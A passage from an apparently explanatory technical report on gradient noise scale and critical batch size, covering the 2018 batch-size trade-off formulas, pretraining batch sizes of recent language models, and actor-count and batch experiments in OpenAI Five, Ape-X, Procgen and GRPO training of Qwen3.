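*ε_opt = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)*

*ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)*

Here *ε_max = 1/H* and *ΔL_max = G²/2H* are the best step size and improvement for a gradient without noise. *B_noise = σ²/G²* is the *gradient noise scale*, the variance of the gradients of individual examples divided by the square of their average.

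If *G* is 1 and estimates from single examples typically differ from it by 30, the noise scale is 900. An update achieves 9% of the maximum improvement with a batch of 90, 50% with a batch of 900 and 91% with a batch of 9,000. Far above the noise scale, more examples add little. Well below it, the improvement from each update is almost proportional to the batch size. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) describes the ideal case, in which *n* updates with batches of *b* examples lower the loss as much as one update with a batch of *nb* examples and a step *n* times as long.

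A real network has millions or billions of parameters. *G* is then a list of slopes, one for each parameter, *H* is a matrix of curvatures, and a matrix *Σ* takes the place of *σ²*. The two formulas keep their form, with a more general noise scale:

*B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG*

(The trace, *tr*, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Calculating *H* is expensive. If the loss curved equally in all directions, *H* would cancel out and leave the simplified noise scale:

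*B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²*

The simplified noise scale takes almost no extra computation to measure in parallel training, where each machine computes a gradient from its own share of the batch before the system averages them. The squared length of a gradient from *B* examples is on average *|G|² + tr(Σ)/B*, so measuring it at two batch sizes is enough to find both unknowns. If the squared length averages 10 for batches of 100 and 2 for batches of 900, then *|G|²* is 1, *tr(Σ)* is 900 and the simplified noise scale is 900.

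### From one update to a whole run

One noiseless update achieves as much as *1 + B_noise/B* updates with batches of *B* examples, which together use *B + B_noise* examples. McCandlish and colleagues add this up over a training run. Let *S_min* be the number of updates that the run would need to reach a certain level of performance without noise, and let *B_crit* be the average noise scale over those updates. The run then needs *S* updates and *E* examples:

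*S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)*

*E = B × S = S_min (B + B_crit)*

Very small batches bring the number of examples down towards a minimum, *E_min = S_min × B_crit*, but require a huge number of updates. Very large batches bring the number of updates down towards *S_min* but require a huge number of examples. Combining the two equations to eliminate *B* gives the trade-off between them:

*(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1*

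The *critical batch size* is *B_crit = E_min/S_min*, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. At this size, a run needs twice each minimum.

*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron whose output is a weighted sum of *N* inputs. The number of examples the neuron needs is proportional to *N + B + 1*, where *B* is the batch size, so the critical batch size is *N + 1*. Larger batches allow longer steps, up to the limit for a noiseless gradient, but they never reduce the number of examples needed.

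Suppose a task has an *S_min* of 10,000 updates and an *E_min* of 100 million episodes, so its critical batch size is 10,000 episodes. As in the earlier toy case, each actor plays one episode per update and the learner's computation takes no time.

| Actors (episodes per batch) | Updates | Total episodes | Run time, 10-minute episodes | Run time, 5-minute episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 110 million | 764 days | 382 days |
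| 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million | 139 days | 69 days |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion | 76 days | 38 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10,100 | 10.1 billion | 70 days | 35 days |

### When more actors can make up for slow ones

The first tenfold increase in actors shortens the run by 82% and nearly doubles the experience it uses. The second cuts the remaining time by 45% but needs 5.5 times as much experience, and the third cuts it by only 8%. A run with ten-minute episodes needs at least 10,000 updates, which take 69 days, however many actors it uses. Doubling the speed of each actor halves both the run time in every row and the 69-day minimum, without using more experience.

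The formula also shows how far additional actors can compensate for slow ones. If each episode takes twice as long, the run must use half as many updates to finish on time. A run with 1,000 actors can do this by switching to 2,222 slow actors, which takes 55,000 updates and 122 million episodes, just 11% more experience than before. A run with 10,000 actors cannot, because half of its 20,000 updates is the minimum, which only an infinite batch could reach. In general, a run with batch size *B* can make up for any slowdown by a factor smaller than *1 + B_crit/B*.

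This calculation assumes that every update waits for complete new episodes. When the learner accepts segments of unfinished games, as OpenAI Five's did, the only delay may be the time all actors together need to fill a batch. In that case the run time is *E* divided by throughput, regardless of each actor's speed. The run still needs at least *S_min* updates, but how long they take then depends on how fast the learner can compute them.

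### Why harder tasks allow larger batches

The noise scale reflects how varied the examples are for the model at its current stage of training. In OpenAI's example, an image classifier may first learn to detect edges and textures, which appear in most images, so a few images are enough to show what needs to change. Later it learns about whole objects, such as cats and dogs, and can process many more images before they become repetitive. The average gradient also shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of the loss, which raises the noise scale if the variance stays about the same.

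In the 2018 experiments, the critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during training, which suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later. According to the theory, the batch size should grow with the square root of the noise scale, but the expected benefit is small. McCandlish and colleagues predicted a gain of about 4% for a network trained to recognize house numbers. In some cases they measured larger gains, though these were still modest.

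Reinforcement learning adds further noise, because chance events in the environment affect the reward and it is often unclear which of many actions earned it. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) analysed tasks in which the only reward comes at the end. The gradient from one episode is then the reward multiplied by a sum with one term for each action. If the reward and the typical size of the terms stay within fixed limits, the gradient's variance grows at most in proportion to the number of actions.

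Their measurements roughly follow this pattern. When they made episodes 40 times as long, going from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose by a factor of 41 in a pendulum task (from 13 to 533 episodes) and by a factor of 28 in HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal learns to run (from 144 to 4,032 episodes).

Longer episodes therefore slow each update if it has to wait for complete episodes, but they also let the run use more actors before the returns diminish. The extra actors don't make up for the slower updates, because a larger critical batch size doesn't in itself lower *S_min*. It can simply mean that the task needs more experience.

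The noise also depends on the training method. In HalfCheetah, adding a second network that predicts future reward, as OpenAI Five did, lowered the noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. But errors in its predictions made the average gradient point in a slightly wrong direction. Larger batches can't correct this, since they reduce only random errors.

### From 20 images to 10 million game observations

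McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and games. For nearly every task, they trained with many batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate for each. They then fitted the trade-off curve to the numbers of updates and examples the runs needed, and compared the resulting critical batch size with the simplified noise scale from a single run. The table shows averages over training for some of the tasks.

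| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing and reconstructing pictures of house numbers | images | 40 | 2 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | images | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting text | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari games | frames | 400 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 3 million | 300,000 |
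| Dota 2, five against five | frames | over 8 million (estimate) | 24 million |

The paper gives an overall range of 20 examples, for the image-compression network, to over 10 million, for five-against-five Dota. The trade-off curve fitted most tasks well. The noise scale usually had the right order of magnitude, but it was 20 times too low for the compression network, 10 times too low for one-against-one Dota and more than four times too high for handwritten digits. The researchers had no explanation for these differences.

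The figure for five-a-side Dota is the least certain. Training at many batch sizes would have cost too much, so the researchers used the Dota team's batch size as a lower bound. If the noise scale of 24 million were exactly right, a batch of eight million would require four times the minimum number of updates, and more actors could have eliminated up to three quarters of those updates.

McCandlish and colleagues also noticed that the noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times as large as for Atari, while the number of updates needed to train a Dota player was "not so much larger". They suggested that much of the extra computing needed for more powerful models may therefore run in parallel. If harder tasks generally increase *B_crit* far more than *S_min*, developers can meet most of the demand for extra experience by adding actors. But two kinds of game are weak evidence for a general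 pattern, and the theory doesn't predict *S_min* for a new task.

### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes the best step size for each batch size, which matters because a more accurate gradient helps mainly by making longer steps safe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses while training a language model on maths problems. With a higher learning rate, the model reached the target in 50% to 67% as many updates as with the smaller batch. With the old learning rate, it needed 75% to 83% as many updates, and so up to 67% more responses in total than with the smaller batch. When developers set the learning rate by a fixed rule instead of tuning it, the critical batch size can depend on that rate and lie far below the noise scale. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*,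 found this in runs with a noise scale above 60,000 responses.

The learning rate also affects the noise scale. A high learning rate keeps the parameters high on the sides of the valley, where the slope is steep compared with the noise, so the noise scale is smaller. When McCandlish and colleagues briefly lowered the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose by the same factor. Noise scale measurements from a badly tuned run can therefore be misleading.

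Measurements of the noise scale agree much better across well-tuned runs. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 433 training runs with language models, image generators and image classifiers. Within each task, the noise scale followed a similar course in all well-tuned runs, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

The quadratic approximation is less secure because it describes one small step, and a training run takes many. The loss of a real network curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The parameters tend to oscillate in the steep directions and move slowly along the flat ones, so the step that most improves the loss immediately may be a poor choice for the run as a whole. Aach and colleagues suspect that uneven curvature explains why the simplified noise scale was below the critical batch size for their language models and image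 generators and above it for their classifiers. The noise scale still followed the overall trend of the critical batch size in all three.

Part of the mismatch comes from different definitions. Aach and colleagues define the critical batch size as the point where the overhead exceeds 20%, whereas the 2018 definition allows twice the minimum number of examples. On the trade-off curve, a 20% overhead corresponds to a fifth of the 2018 critical batch size. Using the 2018 definition removes most of the discrepancy for classifiers. For language models, *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) avoids the noise scale's assumptions by estimating the critical batch size from a small amount of additional training.

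The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers often use other optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) redefines the noise scale for two other families of optimisers. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) derives a critical batch size for Muon, an optimiser used with large language models. This batch size depends on the optimiser's settings as well as the variance of the gradient. The minimum number of updates, *S_min*, therefore depends on both the task and the training method, and a better optimiser might lower it.

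The theory treats examples as random draws from a fixed collection, but in reinforcement learning every update changes the policy and therefore the situations that the actors encounter. Over ten small updates, the policy can learn from situations it reached only because of the first few updates. A single update with a batch ten times as large uses only the old policy's experience.

The noise scale is a particularly poor guide for value-based methods, which learn to predict how much reward each action will lead to. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports little correlation between the noise scale and the best batch size for these methods. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, Park (2026) trained another value-based method on ten Atari games. Early in training, updates often changed which action the policy preferred. Later, these changes became rarer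 and the noise scale rose, so Park expected small batches to work best early and large ones late.

With a larger network, increasing the fixed batch size from 4,096 to 16,384 time steps lowered the score in seven of the ten games. Every run lasted 20 million time steps, so the larger batches also allowed only a quarter as many updates, and the trade-off formula predicts some loss from that alone. But with the same amount of experience, a schedule that started at 2,048 time steps and moved towards 16,384 as the policy settled scored higher than both fixed sizes in eight games. Each score is an average over only three runs, but the pattern suggests large batches do more harm early in training than late.

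## Language model pretraining: millions of tokens in each update

In pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, the model learns to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it. Because the text already exists, training needs no actors to produce it, and an update doesn't change which text the model trains on next. OpenAI Five, by contrast, had to play Dota 2 to generate its training data, and each update changed the games it played next.

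### Every position at once

The chip company AMD trained its Instella-MoE model in batches of 4,096 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Each update therefore averages over about 16.8 million predictions, and the hardware can work on all of them in parallel.

The sequences are separate pieces of text, so different chips can process them at the same time, just as different actors can play separate games. Within a sequence, predicting the 500th token requires the first 499, but training takes those from the text rather than from the network's own predictions. The network can therefore calculate all 4,096 predictions in a single pass, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position.

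Writing new text is different, because the model must generate each token before it can start on the next. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy would take 41 seconds to write one sequence of 4,096 tokens, and about 10,000 years to write the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from 2026, was pretrained on. Pretraining doesn't require the model to write those tokens, so its writing speed doesn't affect how long pretraining takes, though it does matter later, when the model learns from its own answers.

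Parallel hardware makes large batches fast. *The Life of a Token* (2026) follows a batch of 524,288 tokens through GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a single GPU. The GPU has room for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it needs 16 passes, one after another, before it can make an update. With 16 GPUs, each would need one pass, and the update would take about a sixteenth of the time, plus the time to combine their results.

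Some of the work inside an update still has to happen in order. Each layer of a network needs the output of the one before, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. After the last layer, the training program works backwards through all of them to calculate how each parameter should change.

### From 100,000 updates to a few million

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) compiles the batch sizes of well-known models from their developers' reports. Its figures for GPT-3, Llama 3 and Kimi K2 appear below, along with figures from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and AMD's report. Most of the update counts are calculated from the number of tokens and the batch size. For Llama 3, the amount of text is instead calculated from the 1.2 million scheduled updates.

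| Model | Tokens per update | Total tokens | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 32,000, rising to 3.2 million | 0.3 trillion | about 100,000 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 4 million, then 8, then 16 million | about 16 trillion | 1.2 million |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 67 million | 15.5 trillion | 230,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA, 2026) | 25 million | 25 trillion | 990,000 |
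| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | rising to 75.5 million | 32 trillion | at least 420,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | rising to 94.4 million | 33 trillion | at least 350,000 |
| Instella-MoE (AMD, 2026) | 16.8 million | 7.1 trillion | 420,000 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (Japan, 2026) | 2.1 million, then 8.4 million | 10.5 trillion | 3.5 million |
| LLM-jp-4 32B (Japan, 2026) | 4.2 million, then 8.4 million | 10.5 trillion | 2.0 million |

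DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 110 times as much text as GPT-3, in batches up to 30 times as large. It needed only three or four times as many updates, so the sequential part of training grew far less than the total.

The number of updates is partly the developers' choice. The two LLM-jp-4 models were trained on the same amount of text, but the smaller one took 1.5 million more updates because its batches were half as large in the first phase. Llama 3 was trained on about as much text as Kimi K2, but with five times as many updates.

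DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *The Life of a Token* counts about 125,000 tokens for the 100,000 words of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, or 0.8 words per token. At that ratio, which varies with the language and the kind of text, 33 trillion tokens is about 26 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need 200,000 years to read that much. Reading one full batch would take seven months, and the model's parameters change only once per batch.

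### What the critical batch size depends on

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI applied the critical-batch formula to language models. They concluded that the critical batch size rises as the loss falls and doesn't depend directly on model size. But larger models usually also read more text and reach a lower loss, so separating the effects of model size, amount of text and loss takes controlled experiments.

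In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. For each batch size, they tuned the learning rate and other settings, then counted the updates needed to reach a target loss. Like Aach and colleagues, they defined the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more updates than it would with perfectly efficient batches.

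Developers normally lower the learning rate on a schedule, which requires knowing in advance how long the run will be. The experiments needed runs that could continue until they reached the target, so the researchers kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters. This worked about as well as the usual schedules.

When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. On the fitted curve, it rose by a factor of 2.6 between 151 million and 1.2 billion parameters. When every model instead trained to a target set by the same 3.1 billion tokens, the factor was only 1.2. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, increasing the text from about a quarter to four times the usual amount raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing both together, so the growth came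 mainly from the amount of text.

Some developers now use this result to choose batch sizes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted relationship, for *D* tokens of text, as:

*critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47*

To leave a safety margin, the researchers subtracted 20% and rounded down to the nearest power of two. For a run of 152 billion tokens, the formula gives about 4.1 million tokens per batch.

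If batches grow at this rate, the number of updates grows as *D^0.53*, so training on 100 times as much text takes about 11 times as many updates. For 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 52 million tokens, a little over half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch. This extrapolates to more than 1,000 times as much text as the original experiments used, but the result is surprisingly close to the batch sizes developers use.

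An average over the whole run can hide large changes during it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size at different points in the training of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They continued training a saved copy of the model in several branches, each with a different batch size and a learning rate adjusted to match. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss after 2 billion tokens was within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes.

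The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 16.8 million tokens. The curves for models with one billion and seven billion parameters were similar, which supports the finding that model size matters little. The gradient noise scale was too low an estimate of the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same course.

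The plateau is harder to interpret. Developers of recent models have used batches four to six times as large. The test may have kept the estimate low, because changing the batch size temporarily disrupts training. At the largest batch size Merrill and colleagues tried, the loss had only about 60 updates, or 2 billion tokens, to recover. They acknowledge that longer branches might give larger values.

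Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute the formula itself in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only near the end. Zhou and colleagues trained five models with up to a billion parameters at a constant learning rate, in batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first, small batches needed less text to reach a given loss, as the formula predicts. Later in training, large batches needed less text to reach low losses, which the formula rules out.

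They propose replacing the critical batch size with two quantities, the smallest batch that can reach a given loss and the batch that reaches it with the least text. Both rise as the loss falls. But the experiments used the same learning rate for every batch size, while the 2018 theory assumes the best rate for each. When the rate is too high for a small batch, noise keeps pushing the parameters away from the minimum, and the loss stops improving. The crossing may therefore reflect constant learning rates more than batch size, although it still matters to any developer who trains that way.

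These studies don't fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of a lower loss, because the loss falls as the model trains on more text during a run. The evidence against a strong effect of model size is more consistent.

### Why developers enlarge batches during a run

Many developers start training with small batches and enlarge them later, because small batches are informative enough early on. The developers of the search model in *Project Greenhouse* (2026) began with 262,144 tokens per batch and doubled the size three times, to about 2.1 million. Among far larger models, GPT-3's batches grew a hundredfold near the start of its run, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that went from about 1 million to 25 million tokens per batch.

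Merrill and colleagues tested the idea on a model with a billion parameters. One run used small batches throughout, another used large ones, and a third doubled the batch size twice, after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. Each run trained on 608 billion tokens in pretraining and another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero.

| Sequences per batch | Updates | Loss after pretraining | Final loss |
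|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 157,000 | 2.606 | 2.549 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.589 | 2.543 |
| 4,096 | 39,000 | 2.596 | 2.551 |

Increasing the batch size during training cut the number of updates by 43% and gave the lowest loss. Using large batches from the start cut updates by 75%, with a final loss only 0.002 higher than with small batches. Small batches did best at predicting the correct answers to exam-style questions, and large ones did worst. Each schedule was run only once, so differences this small could be partly luck. Constant large batches look like a good choice for a developer in a hurry.

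Other tests also found modest gains in quality. Zhou and colleagues raised the batch size in steps from 2 million to 6 million tokens and got a lower training loss than with a constant 4 million. Over 500 billion tokens, their schedule makes about 12% more updates than the constant batch, so it doesn't shorten the sequential part of training. Li, Bu and Xu derived the best schedule mathematically and report that it reduces the computing needed by 6% to 15%. In their theory, the batch should keep growing if the learning rate stays constant, but a constant batch is best if the rate falls steadily to zero.

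This makes sense because a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of noise. The Greenhouse developers kept the rate fixed and relied on larger batches to reduce noise instead. But the two methods are not fully interchangeable. Li, Bu and Xu compared lowering the learning rate with increasing the batch size nine times, matching how the ratio of learning rate to batch size changed during training. Lowering the learning rate gave the better result every time.

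### Small batches save computing but not time

The 2018 formula implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of text. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that this conflicts with experience with AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models. He fitted a different formula to several hundred existing runs:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ*

Here *L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters, *M* the batch size in tokens and *K* the number of updates. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. For a fixed amount of text *D*, larger batches reduce the third term but leave fewer updates, which increases the fourth. The best batch size balances these effects and grows as *D^0.57*, regardless of model size.

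For 33 trillion tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 30 million tokens. Three earlier formulas he lists give sizes from 19 million (with sequences of 4,096 tokens) to 170 million. The formulas all give larger batches for more text, but the size of the increase differs.

Very small batches may do badly in some experiments because the other settings don't suit them. AdamW, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients over a certain number of updates. If the batch shrinks and that number stays the same, the averages cover much less text. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) argues that small batches can work well, even with plain gradient descent, which keeps no such averages. It also argues against gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several passes before making one update. The single GPU that accumulates gradients over 16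 passes could have made 16 updates in about the same time.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that batch size made almost no difference to a small model's loss when the learning rate was tuned for each size. The model was trained on 10.4 billion tokens, in batches of between 256,000 and 2 million tokens. The losses were within 0.001 of one another up to a million tokens per batch, and within 0.004 at 2 million. The largest batch needed only an eighth as many updates as the smallest, so on enough hardware, training with it could finish much sooner.

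The difference in time becomes decisive for a large model. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens in batches of 64 sequences would take 126 million updates. Epoch AI considers nine months the longest worthwhile run, and to finish in that time, each update could take at most 0.19 seconds. With a single sequence per batch, the run would need 8 billion updates, or one every three milliseconds. Even if such a run used less computing in total, extra chips couldn't shorten it once each update was as fast as the hardware allowed. Good results with small batches are therefore useful mainly to people with few chips, who can't process a large batch in parallel anyway.

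### When sequential updates would limit the largest runs

Developers who want to train on more data in the same time must divide the work among more chips. Each chip then does less arithmetic per update but still has to exchange data with the others, so it spends more of its time waiting. Larger batches help by giving each chip more work between exchanges, but only up to the critical batch size.

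*Data movement limits to frontier model training*, from Epoch AI, estimates two limits on the size of training runs that use chips such as NVIDIA's H100. Beyond about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations in a run, moving data makes the chips noticeably less efficient. At about 10³¹, the run reaches what the paper calls a latency wall. Latency is the minimum delay of a step, however little work it contains. These delays add up over layers and updates, and adding chips doesn't remove them. New hardware or training techniques could move both limits.

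Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is a millionth of the amount at the wall. The largest closed models probably took more, which would put them closer to the wall.

If DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 350,000 updates in nine months, each could take about 68 seconds. Suppose that each layer needs at least a millisecond in each direction (an invented figure). The 61 layers would then need at least 0.12 seconds per update, which adds up to about 12 hours of the nine months.

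How soon this margin runs out depends heavily on whether the critical batch size keeps growing. Developers usually increase the model and the text in about equal proportion, so a run with a million times as much computation would have about 1,000 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much text. If batches could also grow 1,000-fold, the run would need no more updates than today. Under the relationship that Zhang and colleagues found, it would need about 40 times as many updates as today, or 14 million, which leaves 1.7 seconds for each. If the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured is a real ceiling, so that batches can't usefully exceed 16.8 million tokens, the run would need 2 billion updates. Each would have to finish in 12 milliseconds, a tenth of the delay assumed for today's much smaller model.

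## Experiments that change the batch size or the number of actors

The pretraining results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where collecting a larger batch takes more actors or more time. Researchers have varied the batch size or the number of actors for several games, and in 2026 two groups measured the effect of batch size on language models.

### OpenAI Five with larger batches and fewer actors

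Repeating OpenAI Five's full run with different batch sizes was impractical, so Berner and colleagues compared small runs of about a week each. The baseline used batches of 123,000 time steps, an eighth of the size used for Rerun. To double the batch size, they doubled the number of machines that ran the games, GPUs that chose the actions and optimiser GPUs. The larger batches therefore contained more new experience, and each update used proportionally more compute.

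The developers measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. With batches eight times as large, the policy reached a rating of 175 in 2.5 times fewer updates but needed 3.2 times as much experience. They estimated from this result that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch.

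In the trade-off formula, a 2.5-fold saving from a batch eight times as large implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps, less than a tenth of OpenAI Five's largest batch. If that value held for the whole run, OpenAI could have halved its largest batch and made only 8% more updates. But the estimate is probably too low. The developers used the same learning rate for every batch size, which disadvantages large batches. They also stopped early, at a rating of 175, which is far above the 105 of their hand-written program but far below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions. The benefit of large batches was growing as the ratings rose.

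Another of their tests kept the learner the same and changed only the number of actors, which brings it closer to the experiment missing for AlphaZero. With fewer actors, the learner drew each sample from its store more often. Using each sample two or three times made learning about half as fast. With an eighth of the usual actors, the learner used each sample about six times, and the policy never reached a rating of 75. Twice the usual number of actors gave slightly better results than the baseline, even though the learner left much of the experience unused. When the learner uses each sample once on average, random drawing still picks some samples twice and misses others. Fewer actors also meant fewer different games in the store, so repetition may not explain the whole effect.

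To test how stale data affects learning, the developers made the rollout machines hold back their data in a queue. A delay of about eight versions, or 256 updates, slowed learning significantly. They had expected little harm, since the delay was only a few minutes in a run of many weeks and each update changed the policy very little.

A synchronous run eliminated staleness by training only on fresh data and using each sample at most once. The policy improved about as much per update as in the normal asynchronous system, but it took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150, so waiting for fresh data slowed training more than a little staleness did.

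### From 8 to 256 actors on Atari games

In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) trained Ape-X, DeepMind's system for Atari games, with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors, for 35 hours each on six games. A single learner drew batches of 512 time steps from a shared memory, and the number of updates it made did not depend on the number of actors. Scores still rose consistently as the number of actors increased from 8 to 256.

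The reason may be how quickly the actors supplied the learner with data. In the full-size version, each actor played about 35 time steps a second and the learner processed 9,700. At those rates, the learner would use each time step about 35 times with 8 actors and about once with 256. The memory held two million time steps, which is about two hours of play from 8 actors but less than four minutes from 256.

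The actors also explored at different rates, choosing a random action anywhere from less than 0.1% to 40% of the time, so a larger group covered this range more finely. Adding actors therefore made the experience fresher and more varied as well as more plentiful, and the sweep alone can't separate these effects. It does show that more actors can help even when the batch size and the number of updates stay the same. The trade-off formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every example is new.

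Horgan and colleagues also found that more actors led to faster and more reliable learning in four simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run. In the main Atari comparison, Ape-X used 360 actors and reached a median score of 434% of human level in five days. Rainbow, an earlier system that ran on one GPU, reached 223% in ten days, though Ape-X played 114 times as many frames.

### Adjusting the learning rate to the batch

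OpenAI's batch size test did not change the learning rate. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) worked out which settings have to change along with the batch size. They call a training method batch size-invariant if adjusting its other settings can compensate for a change in batch size, so that progress depends only on the total number of examples. Doubling the batch size then halves the number of updates without requiring more examples.

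For plain gradient descent, the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. One update on *2n* examples with a learning rate of *2ε* then has nearly the same result as two updates on *n* examples with a rate of *ε*, as long as each update moves the parameters only slightly. The results differ because the second of the two smaller updates computes its gradient after the first has moved the parameters.

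Most of the systems in these experiments use Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If noise dominates, a gradient averaged over *B* examples has a typical size of about *σ/√B*. With a learning rate of *η*, an update then moves a parameter by *ηG√B/σ* on average, where *G* is the true gradient. A run with *N* examples makes *N/B* updates, so the total movement is:

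*(N/B) × ηG√B/σ = NηG / (σ√B)*

This stays the same if *η* grows with the square root of *B*. Under this square-root rule, the learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples.

Hilton and colleagues tested their adjustments on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They started with 256 parallel copies of each game and reduced the number by factors of four until only one was left. Batches shrank in proportion, so training with a single copy took 256 times as many updates. The final normalised score, averaged over all 16 games, differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. Most of that came from a single game, Heist, and without it the difference was 0.019. (They looked for an explanation for Heist but didn't find one.)

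In these games, parallel copies replaced sequential play almost perfectly over a 256-fold range. The experiment doesn't show where this stops being true, because it started with 256 copies and only tested smaller numbers.

The most important adjustment was to the learning rate, without which training became highly unstable at the smallest batch sizes. The researchers also modified PPO, the method used to train OpenAI Five, which keeps training stable by discouraging the policy from moving too far from an older version of itself. In standard PPO, the older version is the one that generated the data, so changing the batch size also changes how old it is and how fast the policy can move. The researchers instead compared the policy with a running average of its recent parameters, whose age they could set independently of the batch size.

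This also made PPO much less sensitive to staleness. When the researchers delayed the data, even a short delay hurt standard PPO, while the modified version got only slightly worse until the data was about eight rounds of collection old, or more than 500,000 time steps. So staleness may have harmed OpenAI Five partly because of the way PPO handles old data.

### Larger batches on the same hardware

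Li and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent asked whether a language model trains faster with larger batches when the number of chips stays the same. Their comparison of two learning rates was part of a larger experiment with seven batch sizes. They trained a version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,853 maths problems. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training method, GRPO, made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Each batch of answers produced one update.

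The table shows what each run needed to reach about 77% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The learning rate followed the square-root rule in every row except the last.

| Problems per update | Responses per update | Updates | Total responses | Hours | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 | 1.00 |
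| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 | 1.36 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 | 1.41 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 | 1.30 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 | 1.36 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 2,048 | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 | 1.17 |

The model learned about as much from each response at batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 problems per update, but less at 2,048 and 4,096. The same happened with PPO and an internal Tencent model, where batches of 256 to 2,048 responses gave similar learning curves and a batch of 4,096 did not.

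The time a run takes equals the responses it needs, *N*, divided by its throughput, *q*. A larger batch (2) therefore beats a smaller one (1) only if:

*q₂/q₁ > N₂/N₁*

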